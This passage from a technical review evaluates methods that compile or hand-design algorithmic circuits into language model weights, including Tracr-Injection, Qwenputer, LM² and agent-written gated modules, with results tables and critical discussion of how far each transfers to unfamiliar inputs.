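Vergara-Browne and Soto tested whether the model uses these variables by adding noise to the directions that encode the answer to the bracket task. This lowered accuracy more than the same amount of noise in random directions did. I find this test weak, because noise in the answer would lower a model's accuracy however it had computed the answer. Interventions on the intermediate counts, like those Gupta and colleagues use, would be more informative.

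Tests on unfamiliar inputs are a better guide to whether GPT-2 acquired the algorithm:

| Test | Can the compiled network do it? | Tracr-Injection | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets, last one missing | yes | 96.6% | 75.3% |
| Brackets, three times as long | no | 98.5% | 88.6% |
| Brackets, one new type | no | 99.1% | 84.3% |
| Counting, only "x" | yes | 21.9% | 33.3% |
| Counting, three times as long | no | 2.8% | 3.5% |
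| Counting, "z" instead of "y" | yes | 4.6% | 3.0% |
| Addition, carries through every digit | yes | 47.8% | 49.1% |
| Addition, four digits | no | 0.9% | 6.6% |
| Addition, decimals | no | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Tracr-Injection clearly helped on brackets, but two of the three gains came on inputs that the compiled network cannot handle, so faithful copying of that network does not explain those two. The counting results are clearer evidence against a successful transfer. The model's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 4.6% when "z" replaced "y", a change that makes no difference to a program that counts "x". Vergara-Browne and Soto acknowledge that the model does not seem to represent the same variables on inputs very different from its training data. They also ran each experiment with only one random seed.

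### Compiled layers in front of a language model

Fine-tuning mixes the algorithm with the learned weights, which makes it hard to guarantee what either will do afterwards. Vergara-Browne and Soto describe an earlier system that instead kept a compiled RASP network separate and used handwritten rules to decide when that network should generate the output. They question whether this has any advantage over running ordinary code.

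In 2026, several projects put the separate part into the language model's own weights file. Divyansh Agrawal's Qwenputer adds layers to Qwen3.5-4B that work as a 32-bit processor, and QwenPU extends the processor with a unit for vector calculations. Willison (2026) reports that Drew Breunig followed Qwenputer's example and used Claude Opus 5.5 to build the Nintendo Entertainment System's processor into the same model. The resulting model can run games such as Super Mario Bros, though very slowly.

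These systems are interpreters, like Loom, and each token the language model processes advances the program only slightly. QwenPU can run a C implementation of stories260K, a story generator with 260,000 parameters. Chawla and Dhiman calculate that the large model must process about 25,000 tokens to produce one character of a story.

LM² avoids this cost by compiling a story generator directly, so that each token of the large model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, produces one character. The generator predicts the next character from the previous 16 and from eight memory lookups. Each lookup finds what followed the current few letters the last time they occurred. The compiler can reproduce the generator exactly because it uses restricted integer arithmetic. The compiled version occupies 40 new layers in front of Qwen's 24.

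| | QwenPU | LM² |
|---|---|---|
| Host model | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-0.8B |
| Host tokens per character | about 25,000 | 1 |
| Prediction error, bits per character | 0.894 | 1.145 |
| Size of the complete model | 26.7 GB | 18.1 GB |

The two systems run different story generators, so the table does not measure a speed-up of the same network. LM²'s generator is worse at predicting text, and its stories become inconsistent about their characters and objects within a few sentences. LM² is smaller only because its host is smaller. With the 4B host, it takes about 56 GB. Even with the 0.8B host, it is more than ten times as large as the host alone, which takes about 1.6 GB at 16 bits per weight.

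The compiled layers and Qwen's layers hardly interact. The compiled circuit outputs zero on ordinary text, and on story characters it sets a flag that makes Qwen's layers contribute nothing. The merge changed Qwen's predictions slightly through rounding, but 15 of 16 test continuations were identical to the original model's. An external program decides when to start a story by comparing Qwen's scores for "yes" and "no". It chose correctly for 56 of 60 messages, but wrongly sent requests for a haiku and for the history of the Eiffel Tower to the story generator.

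In 300-character tests, the compiled generator matched its integer reference exactly, which confirms that the compiler worked. The result is of little use to interpretability researchers, though, because a compiled network has a known explanation only if people understand its source program. Here the source is itself a trained network with 5.7 million nonzero weights, and nobody wrote down the algorithm it uses.

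### Modules inside existing layers

Rivadeneira Quintero (2026), in *Don't Train It, Write It*, puts new circuits inside a model's existing layers. An AI agent, Claude Code, inspects the weights of a small language model, designs a circuit for a task, and writes a script that calculates the new weights. The circuit consists of extra attention heads and MLP neurons, in groups that almost all have a gate:

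$$x' = x + \mathrm{layer}(x) + g(x)\,\mathrm{group}(x)$$

The gate $g(x)$ is a number calculated from the residual stream. It is positive when the stream shows that the prompt has the task's expected form, and exactly zero otherwise. When it is zero, the layer's computation is unchanged. The agent may not use backpropagation or fit weights to example answers. In each session it can run the model at most 50 times, on up to 512 prompts at a time.

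One such module, for addition, adds 330 neurons and 90 heads to six layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. A head first checks that the word "Reply" is at its expected place in the prompt. Other heads measure the length of the numbers and fetch the two digits for the current column. Two further layers work out the carry from neighbouring columns, and the last layer raises the score of the correct next digit. All ten addition sessions, on two sizes of Qwen, produced modules that solved every test problem with numbers of up to 30 digits, although the agent could run the model only on numbers of up to 12 digits.

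The addition modules can still fail on long carries, which rarely occur in the tests. A carry passes through any column whose digits add up to 9, so in 55,555 + 44,445 it runs through the whole sum. The modules check only a fixed number of columns and can fail when five to eight columns in a row add up to 9, depending on the module. In random numbers, the chance that five given columns all add up to 9 is one in 100,000. ALTA's addition program doesn't have this limit because it passes the carry along one column at a time, but it needs more layers for longer numbers.

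Rivadeneira Quintero also tested multiplication and six subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. One subtask is to determine whether the last person in a chain of statements about liars tells the truth. This is another parity problem, which the modules solve by counting the words that indicate lying and checking whether the count is even. The agent's manual included the methods for this subtask, multiplication, and tracking swapped objects. The agent had to design the circuits itself for finding whether a walk ends at its starting point and for evaluating logical expressions.

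| Test | Host | Without modules | With modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard score | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.95 | 41.05 |
| BIG-Bench Hard score | Gemma 3 1B | 10.25 | 32.86 |

The larger Qwen2.5-7B scores at most 35.01 on the same benchmark. The 1.5B model's whole gain comes from the six subtasks with modules, and its scores on the other 18 did not change, so outscoring the larger model does not show that it reasons better in general. On about a million tokens of Wikipedia text, each combined model made exactly the same predictions as its host at the same numerical precision.

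On multiplication, the modules were correct for numbers of up to 20 digits, though the agent had run the model only on numbers of up to 6 digits. LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights, had 25,600 training examples, as many as the agent could have tried, but got at most 2.1% right on the lengths that the original models could not handle. On new examples of most of the reasoning subtasks, however, LoRA did about as well as the modules.

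Some sessions failed, and some modules were fragile:

- Five of the 50 sessions on multiplication and the reasoning tasks reached the 12-hour limit without producing a module.
- Four of the 45 finished modules had measurable side effects.
- When Rivadeneira Quintero rewrote the test questions, the worst module fell to 76.8% on one subtask.
- In Gemma, no multiplication module could share the model with the modules for tracking objects.
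- On a laptop's graphics chip, three of the five multiplication modules for Qwen gave the original model's answer to a sample problem.

Prompts that nearly match a task's prompt can also open a gate and change the answer, so the perfect score on Wikipedia text doesn't guarantee that a module stays inactive on every unrelated prompt.

This is still far from compiling a RASP program. Tracr and ALTA apply fixed rules to any program in their language, and they choose the embeddings themselves, so each variable starts out in a known form. The agent has to work with the representations of digits, names and positions that a particular model has learned, and it finds a new design each time. Its five addition modules for the same 1.5B model range from 330 to 6,358 neurons. In 21 of 55 sessions, it also set some constants by numerical search, but the search did not use the answers to examples. Each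 module has to be tested for correctness because no compiler guarantees it.

For interpretability research, these modules have the advantage of working inside a real language model and reading its learned representations. Their code also records how the agent calculated every new weight. But the gates keep the new components apart from the old ones, so an interpretability method could find a module by looking for heads that are inactive on ordinary text. Rivadeneira Quintero leaves it to future work to read the circuits back from the weights and check whether they compute what the agent's reports describe.
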